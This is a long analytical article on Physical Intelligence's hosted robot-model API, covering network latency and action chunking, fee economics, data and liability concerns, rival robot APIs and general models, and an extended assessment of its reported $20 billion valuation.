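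Robot.com, one of the early users, had placed nearly 40 of its wheeled R-noid robots with about a dozen businesses by June 2026, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story. Physical Intelligence was helping Robot.com develop a custom model for R-noid. But the article describes Physical Intelligence as only one of Robot.com's AI lab partners, so even a committed customer may be trying to avoid depending on a single lab.

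### Why delay matters to a moving robot

Most of the robots in the launch post used hosted inference, at sites from Japan to Switzerland. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some had network trouble but doesn't say how many or what happened to the robots.

If the model responds a fifth of a second late, a robot arm moving at half a meter a second has traveled 10 centimeters in that time, and the response is based on a picture taken before the arm moved. The same delay would not make a chatbot less useful.

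The delay is manageable because π0.7 predicts movements in chunks of 50 steps, and each chunk covers a full second. Suppose a picture takes 50 milliseconds to reach the server, the model takes 100 to run and the reply takes another 50. The answer arrives 200 milliseconds, or ten steps, after the robot sends the picture. A robot that stopped to wait would pause for a fifth of a second after every chunk, but it can keep moving if it sends the picture ten steps before it needs the answer. When the new chunk arrives, the robot skips the first ten steps, which cover time that has already passed.

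The two chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk was taking the gripper around the left side of a cup and the new one goes around the right, the arm will jerk when it switches. Physical Intelligence's real-time chunking method, published in 2025, deals with this by holding fixed the steps the arm will take before the new chunk arrives and making the model continue from them.

The spare steps also cover short network failures. A robot that normally switches after 25 of its 50 steps can keep moving for another half second before it has to stop. But chunking does not make a robot react faster. If a plate slips just after the robot sends a picture, the arm keeps moving as though its grip were still firm until the robot receives the response to a later picture. Hosted inference is therefore better suited to folding laundry than to catching a falling plate or seating a tight connector.

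Moving the model onto the robot would remove the network delay, but Li doubts that this would be enough on its own. Models that remember more and plan further ahead need more computing power, which is limited on a robot by electricity, heat, battery life and cost. A server in the same building is a compromise, since it shortens the network path without adding weight to the robot.

### Paying to test, but not to deploy

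For the article that TMTPost carried, the Chinese business publication AIX Finance asked researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs about the API shortly before the funding reports. Most expected it to affect the industry but were less sure that it would sell.

Jiabin, an entrepreneur in Singapore who works on robot applications, expects robot makers to pay for testing but to find a continuing fee too expensive once they sell robots to businesses. Jiabin says labor is still cheap enough in many workplaces in China that the return on a robot is already low.

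Physical Intelligence's fee is unknown, but a competitor has published one. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) offers a hosted robot model from $3 an hour. If robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, as Epoch AI's interviews suggest, an hour of robot work replaces between 6 and 20 minutes of a person's time. The labor saved in each robot-hour would then be as follows, before paying for the robot or for human help:

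| Cost of a worker per hour (assumed) | Robot at a third of human speed | Robot at a tenth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $8.33 | $2.50 |
| $6 | $2.00 | $0.60 |

A $3 hourly fee is workable in only one of the four cases. Running the robot all night does not help, because the fee is charged for those hours too. Jiabin's objection is therefore strong wherever labor is cheap, and it also holds in rich countries if the robot is very slow.

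The best reply is that the fee does not have to make sense everywhere. Every site whose location is given in the launch post is in a high-wage country, and a faster model would make each hour of robot work more valuable. Physical Intelligence could also charge per finished item, so customers would not pay extra for a slow robot. Jiabin thinks the API has some use even without long deployments, because robot makers could use it to find out what their hardware can do and which jobs are worth pursuing. That would bring in some money, but a customer that tests once and leaves is worth far less than one that pays for every working hour.

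### Who gains from the uploaded data

Gashero, an engineer, expects companies with the best data to keep it away from a model that also serves their competitors. Gashero told TMTPost that recordings of failures and each site's working procedures are often a robotics company's main assets. Uploading them could also expose them to leaks.

A researcher who goes by the pen name 硅基漫步 countered that many hardware and application companies do not want to train their own models and would rather connect to a strong one. Several interviewees agreed that the industry does not need every company to build its own base model. Chen compared Physical Intelligence with Momenta, a Chinese company that supplies driving systems to several competing carmakers and builds no cars itself.

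Both sides can be right about different customers. A start-up with little data risks little by uploading it, while a company that has run thousands of robots for years risks much more. Physical Intelligence might then get plenty of customers but not the recordings it most needs for its data flywheel.

A good contract could settle most of this, but Physical Intelligence does not appear to have published the API's terms. The launch post says that the company learns how to improve its models from their use, which could mean anything from reading feedback to training on every upload. A careful customer would want answers to at least these questions:

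- Can Physical Intelligence train its general models on the uploaded data, and can a customer refuse?
- How long does it keep the recordings, and does it delete them when the customer leaves?
- Can the customer take the fine-tuned model away, or only use it through the API?

Weave and Ultra let Physical Intelligence use their recordings in its general training, and seem to have got better robots in return. But they worked closely with the company, and API users may not get the same terms.

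### Factories that keep their data on site

TMTPost reports that many factories, public bodies and shops in China do not let data leave their own systems. They cannot use an API that runs only in the supplier's cloud, however good the model is. They want to run the model on their own servers, in a private cloud or on a computer beside the robot.

It is technically possible for customers to run the model on their own servers. Physical Intelligence already lets anyone download its older models, and its launch post says that most of the applications used hosted inference through the API, which implies that a few ran some other way. The difficulty is commercial, because a model on a customer's server is easier to copy and harder to update, and the supplier learns less about how it fails. Supporting many private installations would also take engineers' time, which the API was supposed to save.

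### Who pays when a robot fails

Suppose a wheel loader running a fine-tuned model damages a truck. The cause might be the general model, poor demonstrations, a dirty camera or a dropped connection, and a different company may be responsible for each. TMTPost's interviewees say the customer bears all the risk if the supplier provides only logs and test results and takes no part in acceptance tests, rollbacks or compensation. Chinese customers in particular are used to paying for a finished project once it passes an agreed test.

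Physical Intelligence presents rapid model updates as an advantage of the API, but a factory that spent weeks testing one version might not want it replaced without warning. It would probably insist on the right to keep using the old version.

Other robot software suppliers protect themselves by making the customer responsible for safety. The *Robot Operating Terms of Service* from Intrinsic, which started inside Alphabet, require the customer to test and monitor robots that run its solutions and to ensure that they operate safely. If Physical Intelligence does the same, the risk will pass to companies such as Ultra and Actor, which know the site and can watch the robot. This arrangement is workable and resembles construction, where the builder answers for a crane and the maker of its control software usually does not deal with the building's owner. But the company that takes the risk will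 want to be paid for it, which leaves less of the customer's money for the model.

### Rival robot APIs

Even if customers accept these terms, Physical Intelligence can charge high prices only while its models are clearly better than the alternatives. The API makes it easier for customers to check whether they are. 硅基漫步 told TMTPost that the obvious experiment is to train a rival model on the same data and compare the two. A customer can run both on the same robot, which is a much better test than comparing the two companies' videos. TMTPost adds that Chinese model companies are hesitant to open APIs partly because customers could use such comparisons to push prices down.

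Dream Labs released its API within a week of Physical Intelligence's. Former members of Nvidia's GR00T robotics team founded the company, which raised $90 million in seed funding. Its model, Dream-1, is a world action model. Unlike a VLA, it also predicts how the scene will look as the robot acts, so it learns from video how objects behave.

Dream-1 outputs the position of each gripper and whether it should open or close. Each robot's own software then works out how to bend the joints. This makes it easier to use the same model on different arms, and Dream Labs says that Dream-1 can control two-armed robots it has never seen without any fine-tuning. The company shows 21 clips of real two-armed robots and reports that the model can even control the PR2, a research robot released 18 years ago. Physical Intelligence's API, by contrast, starts with the customer uploading data.

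吕 (2026) reports in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* that Dream-1 does not plan the arm's whole path, so it can fail near obstacles or when a joint reaches its limit. It also covers only two-armed robots with simple grippers, not walking or hands with fingers. Dream Labs sells fine-tuning for cases where the basic model falls short. Li notes that in the company's own simulated tests, fine-tuning helped most but not all robots follow instructions better.

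In the evaluation that Dream Labs published, Dream-1 scored an average of 59% per task, and each attempt cost nearly a sixteenth as much as one by Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general models. This is good evidence that a specialized model can be much cheaper to run than a general one. But the evaluation doesn't compare Dream-1 with any of Physical Intelligence's models and, as 吕 points out, doesn't show that Dream-1 could work for long periods without supervision.

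Some testing has taken place outside Dream Labs' own premises. The company shows clips from twelve partner and beta-test sites, including Robocurve, which Y Combinator describes as a start-up that builds evaluations of robot AI. An experienced evaluator is a more credible source than an ordinary customer. But the clip of Robocurve's robot standing three bottles upright is a demonstration without a count of failures, so it is little evidence of reliability.

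Dream Labs also expects the first buyers to be hobbyists and small teams, who may buy an imperfect robot because they enjoy it. Businesses, it argues, make "a spreadsheet decision" and reject a robot that does worse than a person on cost, speed or reliability. A working pair of robot arms can now cost about $2,000. If Dream Labs is right, the first large market for robot APIs could consist of many small accounts, and a low published price would matter more to them than small gains in performance.

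In China, the robotics company Dexmal began offering hosted models in July 2026 and expanded its training service in November. Li describes a process much like the Pi API's, in which customers follow a guide to what data to record, and software on the robot carries out several steps at a time and retries lost requests. Dexmal accepts recordings in a widely used open format, so customers can reuse data they have already collected. It also offers training with Recap, the method for learning from practice that Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. A competitor can adopt a published method within a year, though it still has to make the method work with its own model.

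Dexmal reports that robots using its service feed more than 1,200 parcels an hour onto a conveyor with over 99% success. At that speed, a 99% success rate would mean a failure about every five minutes. The figures are Dexmal's own, and Li's article openly favors the company, but they suggest that Physical Intelligence is not the only company with models in real warehouses.

### Physical Intelligence's own free models

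Physical Intelligence's own free models are some of the cheapest competition for a hosted model. When it released the openpi code and the π0 model, Physical Intelligence (2025) reported that between 1 and 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks in its own experiments. It later added π0.5. A developer with suitable computers can use either model without joining a waitlist, paying a fee, connecting to a network or sharing any data.

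The company warned that π0 "may or may not work for you". It had developed π0 on its own robots and did not expect every attempt to adapt it to succeed. The API is meant to offer newer models that need less data, and to spare customers from maintaining a training system. How much less data the models need is commercially very important, but Physical Intelligence has not published a comparison. If a developer needs two hours of recordings instead of twenty, the savings may cover the fee before the robot starts work.

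Multiverse Computing, which specializes in compressing AI models, has made the free option more practical. In early December 2026 it released two versions of π0.5 that are 60% smaller, according to the news digest *Robotics & physical AI* from AIAIAI.FYI. Both run on a small Nvidia robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the original. Multiverse reports that one of them, Ash-Droid, scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces tests, compared with 20.5% for the original.

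With the smaller models, everything can stay on the robot, which fairly directly answers the objection about factories' data and also removes the network delay. But a model that improves as it shrinks has probably had extra training for the task, so the improvement may not carry over to other work. And 30.8% is still far too low for a job without a person nearby. Free models limit what Physical Intelligence can charge for easy tasks, but they put much less pressure on the price of a model that can do difficult ones, provided the company's newest models keep their lead.

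### Google, OpenAI and the Chinese labs

Google DeepMind is a more serious competitor than any start-up, because it trains general models and robot models and can pay for both. In November 2026 it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

The trial shows that a demanding manufacturer will let a rival supplier's model onto its lines and that the model can do a useful job there most of the time, but not that Mercedes-Benz will buy the system. If the 96% refers to single parts, the robot fails on one in 25. At about that rate, the cost of human help starts to decide whether a robot is worth having. A result on one kind of job also doesn't show how much work it would take to adapt the model to a different robot.

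OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Dina lists it among Physical Intelligence's rivals because it is hiring for robotics. The hiring suggests that OpenAI intends to build a product but doesn't show that it has one, and it could still use its robotics staff for research. TMTPost also names OpenAI as an investor in Physical Intelligence, so it would gain something if the start-up succeeded, but if its stake is small, it may still prefer to win the market itself.

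DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of large language models, are also working on a "brain" for humanoid robots, the Financial Times reported in early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. There is no product yet. Both have let people download their main language models, and a robot model released the same way would be hard to undercut on price and would suit the factories that want to keep their data in-house.

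### General models that control robots directly

A company might not need a robot model if an ordinary language model could do the work. In tests that included its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found that general models could not control humanoid robots without a separate, already trained controller, although newer models did better. Later results, from autumn 2026, are stronger.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with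 43.

Astra's performance varied widely by task. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and those three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes. The conveyor task looks much like factory work. But across all nine models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Physical Intelligence has spent the most effort on soft or awkward objects like these.

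The test shows that a general model can learn some physical jobs from a few minutes of practice and its own notes, without human demonstrations. It included no specialized robot model, so it doesn't show whether Astra would beat π0.7 on the same tasks, and success in a simulator is weaker evidence than success on a real robot. But three days later, 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reported that Astra and Fable both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test with scenes from jobs such as making milk tea and coffee.

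In a simulated contest from October, four general models beat the specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four lost to a specialized model called Paimon at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one task, a model recognized a pot but gripped it badly until someone told it to hold the handles. The complete system was also slow. In one set of experiments, it took 32.5 minutes per task to make about 17 planning decisions, or nearly two minutes per decision.

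The two kinds of model may complement each other for now, with a general model choosing the steps and a π model carrying them out. Physical Intelligence would then still have a product to sell, but it would share the customer's budget with a much larger company.

How long that lasts depends on how fast general models improve. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into one rating, which gives the odds that one model will outscore another. General models now hold the first two places. For two years, the leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and Astra's are now roughly 100 to 1. Specialized robot models are still improving at the slower rate.

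π0 dates from 2024, so those odds do not measure Astra against Physical Intelligence's latest models. Nor does a high rating mean that a robot is ready for work. On the hardest tasks of a test with real robots, the best general model finishes one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 of model use per finished task. That is about $11.50 and 3 minutes per attempt, and most of the cost per finished task comes from paying for nine failures. If the recent pace continued for a year, Playground calculates, the top model would finish nine in ten at about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace it would finish only a quarter.

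Three months of data is little to base a one-year forecast on, and Playground benefits from interest in robot models because it sells evaluations of them. Still, Astra scores 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, and Playground believes the jump came from AI companies starting to train their general models specifically for robots. If Playground is right, Physical Intelligence can no longer assume that the largest laboratories will leave robot control to specialists. Even $12 a task, though, would be far too expensive for many warehouse and household jobs.

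A different use of general models avoids most of that cost. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a team that developed robot programs with Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran them without any model. A two-armed robot with three cameras attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded 92% of the time. The customer pays for the model while writing the program, and afterwards has no hourly fee, no network delay and no recordings to send to a supplier. This may be the closest substitute for the Pi API for a factory that repeats the same few jobs. It is less promising for a laundry, where every garment arrives in a different heap and nobody can predict which situations the program will have to handle.

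## What a $20 billion valuation assumes

Dream Labs' fee of $3 an hour can be used to estimate how large Physical Intelligence's business would have to become to reward investors who buy in at $20 billion. That valuation is based on the price of a small number of new shares, and nobody has offered to pay that much for the whole company.

### How a small purchase sets the price of a whole company

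In a funding round, the company and its new investors agree on a price per share. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by all the company's shares, including those it has set aside for staff stock options. If the $20 billion is post-money, $1 billion would buy 5% of Physical Intelligence, and the price of those shares would be used to value the other 95%.

A listed company's value is calculated with the same multiplication, but thousands of people trade its shares, and anyone who finds the price too high can sell. A private round needs only a few willing buyers, so investors who thought $20 billion was too much have no effect on the figure.

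The multiplication also treats all shares as equal, which they rarely are in a start-up. New investors usually get preferred shares, which carry protections, while founders and employees mostly hold common shares, which do not. Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, give the example of the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million new preferred shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. The press multiplied that price by Square's 388 million shares of all kinds and reported a value of $6 billion. Thirteen months later, Square listed on the stock market at $9 a share. The 2014 investors, unlike employees, had a contract that promised them at least $18.56 worth of stock for each share, so Square gave them $93 million of extra shares to make up the difference.

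### What the investors' protections are worth

The most common protection is a liquidation preference, the right to get money back before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closes. Walker's *1.5x Liquidation Preference in Seed Rounds Is Not Market* gives the example of an investor who paid $10 million and owns 20% of a company. When the company is sold, the investor can take either the $10 million or 20% of the price. If the price is $100 million, the investor chooses the 20%, which is worth $20 million. If the price is only $30 million, 20% is worth $6 million, so the investor takes the $10 million.

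For an investor who put in I at a post-money valuation of P, the payout when the company sells for X is:

payout = max{(I ÷ P) × X, min{I, X}}

Suppose the new investors in Physical Intelligence put in $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation on these terms, and the company later sells for $5 billion. Their 5% would be worth $250 million, so they would take back their $1 billion instead and lose nothing, even though the company sold for a quarter of its valuation. If every earlier round has the same protection, investors have first claim on about $3.1 billion, and a sale at $3 billion would leave the founders and staff with nothing for their common shares.

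A preferred share is therefore worth more than a common one, and multiplying its price by all the shares overstates the value of the company. Gornall and Strebulaev measured by how much. They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and had lawyers and law students extract each investor's rights from the companies' charters. They then calculated each company's value in three steps:

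1. Assume that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, protections included.
2. Pick a trial value for the whole company, model the range of prices at which it might later sell or list, and work out what the contracts would pay those investors in each case.
3. Adjust the trial value until the average payout, discounted to the present, equals what the investors paid.

In symbols, the method finds the present company value X₀ that satisfies:

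I = E[e^(−rT) × f(X_T)]

T is the time until the company is sold or goes public, which averages four years. X_T is the company's value at that time, which depends on X₀ and on an annual volatility of 90%. The function f gives the investors' payout under their contracts, and r is the interest rate. E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted as in standard option pricing.

In the final version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev found that reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double fair value. The price of the newest shares overstated the value of common shares by 56% on average, and 65 of the 135 companies had a fair value below $1 billion. The method valued Square at $2.2 billion, compared with its reported $6 billion. The stock market later valued it at $2.66 billion, excluding the new money, which was much closer to the model's figure.

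If Physical Intelligence were overvalued by the 48% average, its $20 billion valuation would fall to $13.5 billion. That estimate may be too low, because some of the 135 companies had given investors unusually generous terms, such as a guaranteed profit in a stock market listing. With standard terms, a company that sells 10% of itself at a $1 billion valuation is worth $771 million in the model, so the headline figure is 30% too high. The overvaluation rises to 44% if the company sells only 1%, because a small claim that gets paid first is very safe. A 5% sale falls between the two, which suggests a fair value of roughly $14 billion to $15 billion for Physical Intelligence.

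The true gap could be smaller. Preferred shares usually turn into common shares when a company goes public, and in the model, larger companies are more likely to do so. Part of the gap also comes from counting stock options that nobody has received yet.

The new investors' terms are the main unknown. The law firm Fenwick found that liquidation preferences above the original investment remained rare in early 2026, as did participating preferred shares, which let investors recover their investment and then take a share of what remains. According to Carta's *Founders Should Not Accept Liq Prefs Above 1x at Seed*, tough terms are more common in later rounds than early ones, but a company with eager investors has little reason to accept them.

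Generous terms for new investors can raise a company's reported valuation even as the company loses value. In 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX reported a valuation 36% above its previous one by promising new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev calculate that its fair value had fallen by 67%. Nobody has reported similar terms at Physical Intelligence, but seeing the terms would show how much of the near-doubling in its valuation since the last round reflects a real increase in value.

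The study also assumes that investors paid a fair price, so it does not test whether they are right about a company's prospects. It corrects for the effect of the contracts but not for any excess optimism.

### The revenue that would repay the investors

How much Physical Intelligence would have to earn depends on what its investors want and what its customers pay. None of the following assumptions comes from the company:

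- The new investors want five times their money in seven years, or about 26% a year.
- Later funding rounds dilute their stake by a fifth, from 5% to 4%.
- In seven years, buyers value the company at ten times its annual revenue.
- Customers pay $3 per robot-hour, Dream Labs' starting price.
- Each robot works 4,000 hours a year, which is two eight-hour shifts on 250 days.

The investors put in $1 billion and need $5 billion back, so their 4% has to be worth $5 billion:

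company value = $5 billion ÷ 0.04 = $125 billion

annual revenue = $125 billion ÷ 10 = $12.5 billion

robots = $12.5 billion ÷ ($3 × 4,000) ≈ 1.04 million

The revenue is 125 times the run rate that Skild AI announced in September 2026, and Physical Intelligence would be starting from nothing.

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. To reach a million robots, Physical Intelligence would need paying customers for a fifth as many as the world's factories now use. IFR (2026) also reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. A million robots would equal about four years of sales at that rate.

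The market is growing, which helps. IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If that growth continued, they would install about 6.1 million between 2027 and 2033, and Physical Intelligence would need one robot for every six installed. But China accounted for 59% of installations in 2025, and many Chinese factories will not send data to an outside supplier's cloud. The rest of the world installed only about 250,000 robots that year.

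These counts give a sense of scale but are not an upper limit. Most factory robots repeat one programmed movement and don't need a general model. But a model that worked well could create demand for robots in places that don't use them today. Physical Intelligence's models can also run on standard industrial arms, so some of the million could be machines customers already own.

The assumed dilution is probably too low. If the new round closes at $20 billion post-money, three later rounds will have reduced the 2024 Series A investors' share by about 23% in two years, before counting new shares for staff. A company with no revenue and expensive research could easily dilute its new investors by 40% over seven years. Physical Intelligence would then have to be worth $167 billion to give them the same return.

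### Changing the multiple, the price and the odds

The number of robots is very sensitive to the assumptions about price and revenue multiple. All of the following combinations produce a company worth $125 billion, with robots that work 4,000 hours a year:

| Company value ÷ revenue | Revenue needed | Robots at $1 an hour | Robots at $3 an hour | Robots at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $25 billion | 6.3 million | 2.1 million | 625,000 |
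| 10 | $12.5 billion | 3.1 million | 1.0 million | 313,000 |
| 20 | $6.25 billion | 1.6 million | 521,000 | 156,000 |

At a fee of $10 an hour and a valuation of 20 times revenue, the company needs 156,000 robots, fewer than factories now install in four months. That is believable for a successful supplier. But where workers cost $25 an hour, a robot has to work at 40% of human speed to save its customer enough in labor costs to cover the fee, and Epoch AI estimates that typical robots are slower than that. Investors would also pay 20 times revenue only if they still expected fast growth in 2033.

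The price Physical Intelligence charges and its revenue multiple are likely to move together. If the company keeps a clear lead, it can charge more, and investors will pay more for each dollar of its revenue. If free models and rival APIs catch up, both will fall, and the company could need millions of robots to justify the valuation.

The valuation also depends on computing costs. If the cost of the chips that run π0.7 takes up much of a $3 fee, investors will value the revenue less than an ordinary software company's.

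A household robot that worked only an hour a day at $3 an hour would bring in $1,095 a year, so the company would need more than 11 million of them to reach $12.5 billion. A monthly subscription would suit households better than an hourly fee.

Physical Intelligence could also sell complete systems. Skild's figures imply revenue of at least $110,000 per robot each year, probably including equipment and installation. At that rate, annual revenue of $12.5 billion would take about 114,000 robots. But supplying equipment and installation costs money, so buyers would probably value the company at less than ten times revenue, and it would need to sell more.

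So far the arithmetic assumes that Physical Intelligence succeeds. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance and is otherwise worthless. To average five times their money, investors need 20 times their money in the case where it succeeds:

value on success = $5 billion ÷ (0.25 × 0.04) = $500 billion

If the company succeeded, it would have to be worth $500 billion. At ten times revenue, that would take $50 billion a year, or about 4.2 million robots each bringing in $3 an hour. The liquidation preference would lower the required value only to $425 billion, even if investors got all their money back every time the company failed.

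An average of 26% a year is a demanding target. Investors who would accept an average of twice their money in seven years, about 10% a year, need a company worth $200 billion on success at the same one-in-four odds. That means $20 billion of revenue, or about 1.7 million robots. Others may aim for five times their money only when a bet succeeds, but at those odds they would average just 1.25 times, or 3.2% a year, which is a poor return for so much risk.

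Physical Intelligence could also end up between failure and the best case. It could become a useful supplier worth $30 billion, or a larger company could buy it for its researchers. With these outcomes included, the best case would not have to be as valuable or as likely to justify the price, though a $30 billion company would return only 1.2 times the investors' money after dilution. The price makes most sense to someone who believes that the chance of success is much higher than one in four, or that a general robot model would be one of the most valuable products in the world.

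### What investors have paid for similar companies

Investors can also judge the price by what others have paid for similar companies. Among those with revenue, Skild has the strategy closest to Physical Intelligence's. SoftBank led Skild's last funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026).

Figure AI has a higher valuation, though part of it is for its humanoid robots. The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026) dates Figure's last completed round to September 2025. The next round is much less certain. IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026) relays a report in The Information, based on one source, that Nvidia had discussed investing another $1 billion. The headline of Blake's *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (2026) reads as if the deal were done,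 but the article describes only talks.

Generalist AI has the product most like Physical Intelligence's. It raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in its latest round (Dotson, 2026). According to 吕, that valuation includes the new money.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Amount | Reported revenue | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | September 2025 | $39 billion post-money | Over $1 billion | No figure | Closed | The News International |
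| Skild AI | January 2026 | Over $14 billion | About $1.4 billion | About $30 million in 2025, $100 million run rate by September 2026 | Closed | Bloomberg, The Next Web |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $2 billion post-money | $400 million | No figure | Closed | Dotson, 吕 |
| Figure AI | October 2026 | About $38 billion pre-money | $1 billion from Nvidia | No figure | Discussed only | IT之家, Blake |
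| Physical Intelligence | October 2026 | About $20 billion | At least $1 billion | None | Discussed only | Dina |

A $20 billion valuation looks ordinary next to Skild's and Figure's, but expensive next to that of Generalist, which has a similar plan and is valued at a tenth as much. Physical Intelligence has raised about four times as much money as Generalist and has robots working for more outside companies, but neither fact obviously accounts for a tenfold difference. Generalist's round also came four months before the talks, and valuations in this field can rise quickly, as Skild's did when it more than tripled in seven months.

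Skild's $14 billion valuation was about 470 times its 2025 revenue, and 140 times the run rate it reached eight months after the round. At 140 times, Physical Intelligence would need a run rate of $143 million to justify $20 billion, a far easier target than $12.5 billion. But this lower target assumes that 140 times revenue is a reasonable valuation for Skild, and Skild's investors may have been too optimistic.

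The companies also share investors, so their prices are not independent judgments. Jeff Bezos or his investment firm has backed Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist, and Nvidia has backed Skild, Figure and Generalist. A few investors who share one belief about robots can raise prices across the group, and each deal then becomes evidence for the next. Comparable deals show what investors are willing to pay, but the entire group may be mispriced.

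### Whether robotics funding is a bubble

Robotics and physical AI start-ups raised $27.6 billion in 1,009 deals in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, according to the financial data firm PitchBook. Two people have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. One of them, the investor Janis Skriveris, writes in The Robot Report that they mark the start of an inevitable disruption. Skriveris expects general-purpose models to do for hardware what large language models did for business software, but only after start-ups run into a "corporate adoption wall" of slow purchasing and difficult integration.

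O'Shei (2026), in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics*, answers that this confuses distributing software with running machines. A language model can reach customers worldwide overnight through an API, but a robot wears out, its sensors drift, and one unhandled failure can stop a production line. O'Shei, who teaches app development at a Paris university, argues that these interruptions cost enough to cancel the expected savings on labor. O'Shei therefore treats multi-billion-dollar valuations as a sign of investor demand for the sector, and thinks buyers should look at a robot's uptime instead.

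O'Shei is right that an API does not remove the physical work. Physical Intelligence leaves most of that work to its customers, who also keep a larger share of what each robot earns. The objection about wear and stoppages applies to nearly every robot business. O'Shei's point that training in simulation leaves many practical problems unsolved applies less to Physical Intelligence, which trains mainly on real robots. O'Shei gives no figures for how often pilots stall or what the stoppages cost. Skriveris, as an investor, benefits if enthusiasm for the field continues.

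Figure's funding talks suggest that investors are not bidding up every robotics company regardless of price, as they might in a simple bubble. A pre-money valuation of $38 billion would leave Figure's share price flat or slightly lower than a year earlier, even though the company has since built its thousandth Figure 03 robot and reported much lower production costs. But the 2025 valuation may also have been so high that a year of progress has only begun to justify it.

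Nvidia may also have reasons to invest that have little to do with Figure's profits. IT之家 reports that Nvidia holds $99 billion in cash and securities, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, worries that demand for AI may cool. It also reports that he wants thousands of AI models to flourish so that Nvidia depends less on a few large customers. Three customers provided 44% of Nvidia's sales in the six months to July 2026. If Nvidia's money helps a robotics company buy more computing, Nvidia can gain even when its shares in that company do badly.

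Figure has committed $3.5 billion to Nscale, a computing provider that Nvidia backs as well as Figure (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*). That is nearly twice the $1.9 billion Figure had raised, so it will need revenue or more investors to pay for it. Unlike Nvidia, the reported leaders of Physical Intelligence's round, Avenir and Lux Capital, do not sell chips, so their price is somewhat better evidence of what the company is worth.

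Professional investors can think a price is too high and still pay it. Gornall and Strebulaev cite a 2017 survey in which 91% of venture capitalists said unicorns were overvalued. One reason to invest anyway is that preferred shares can protect buyers, returning their money even if the company is sold for a small fraction of its headline value. Another is the hope of selling to someone more optimistic, which drives bubbles.

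Few buyers could afford the whole company at $125 billion, so that hope would probably depend on a stock market listing. Listing has recently become harder for some robot makers. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved a planned listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid companies. Physical Intelligence does not make humanoids and would not need to list for years, but its new investors would normally lose their liquidation preference when it listed.
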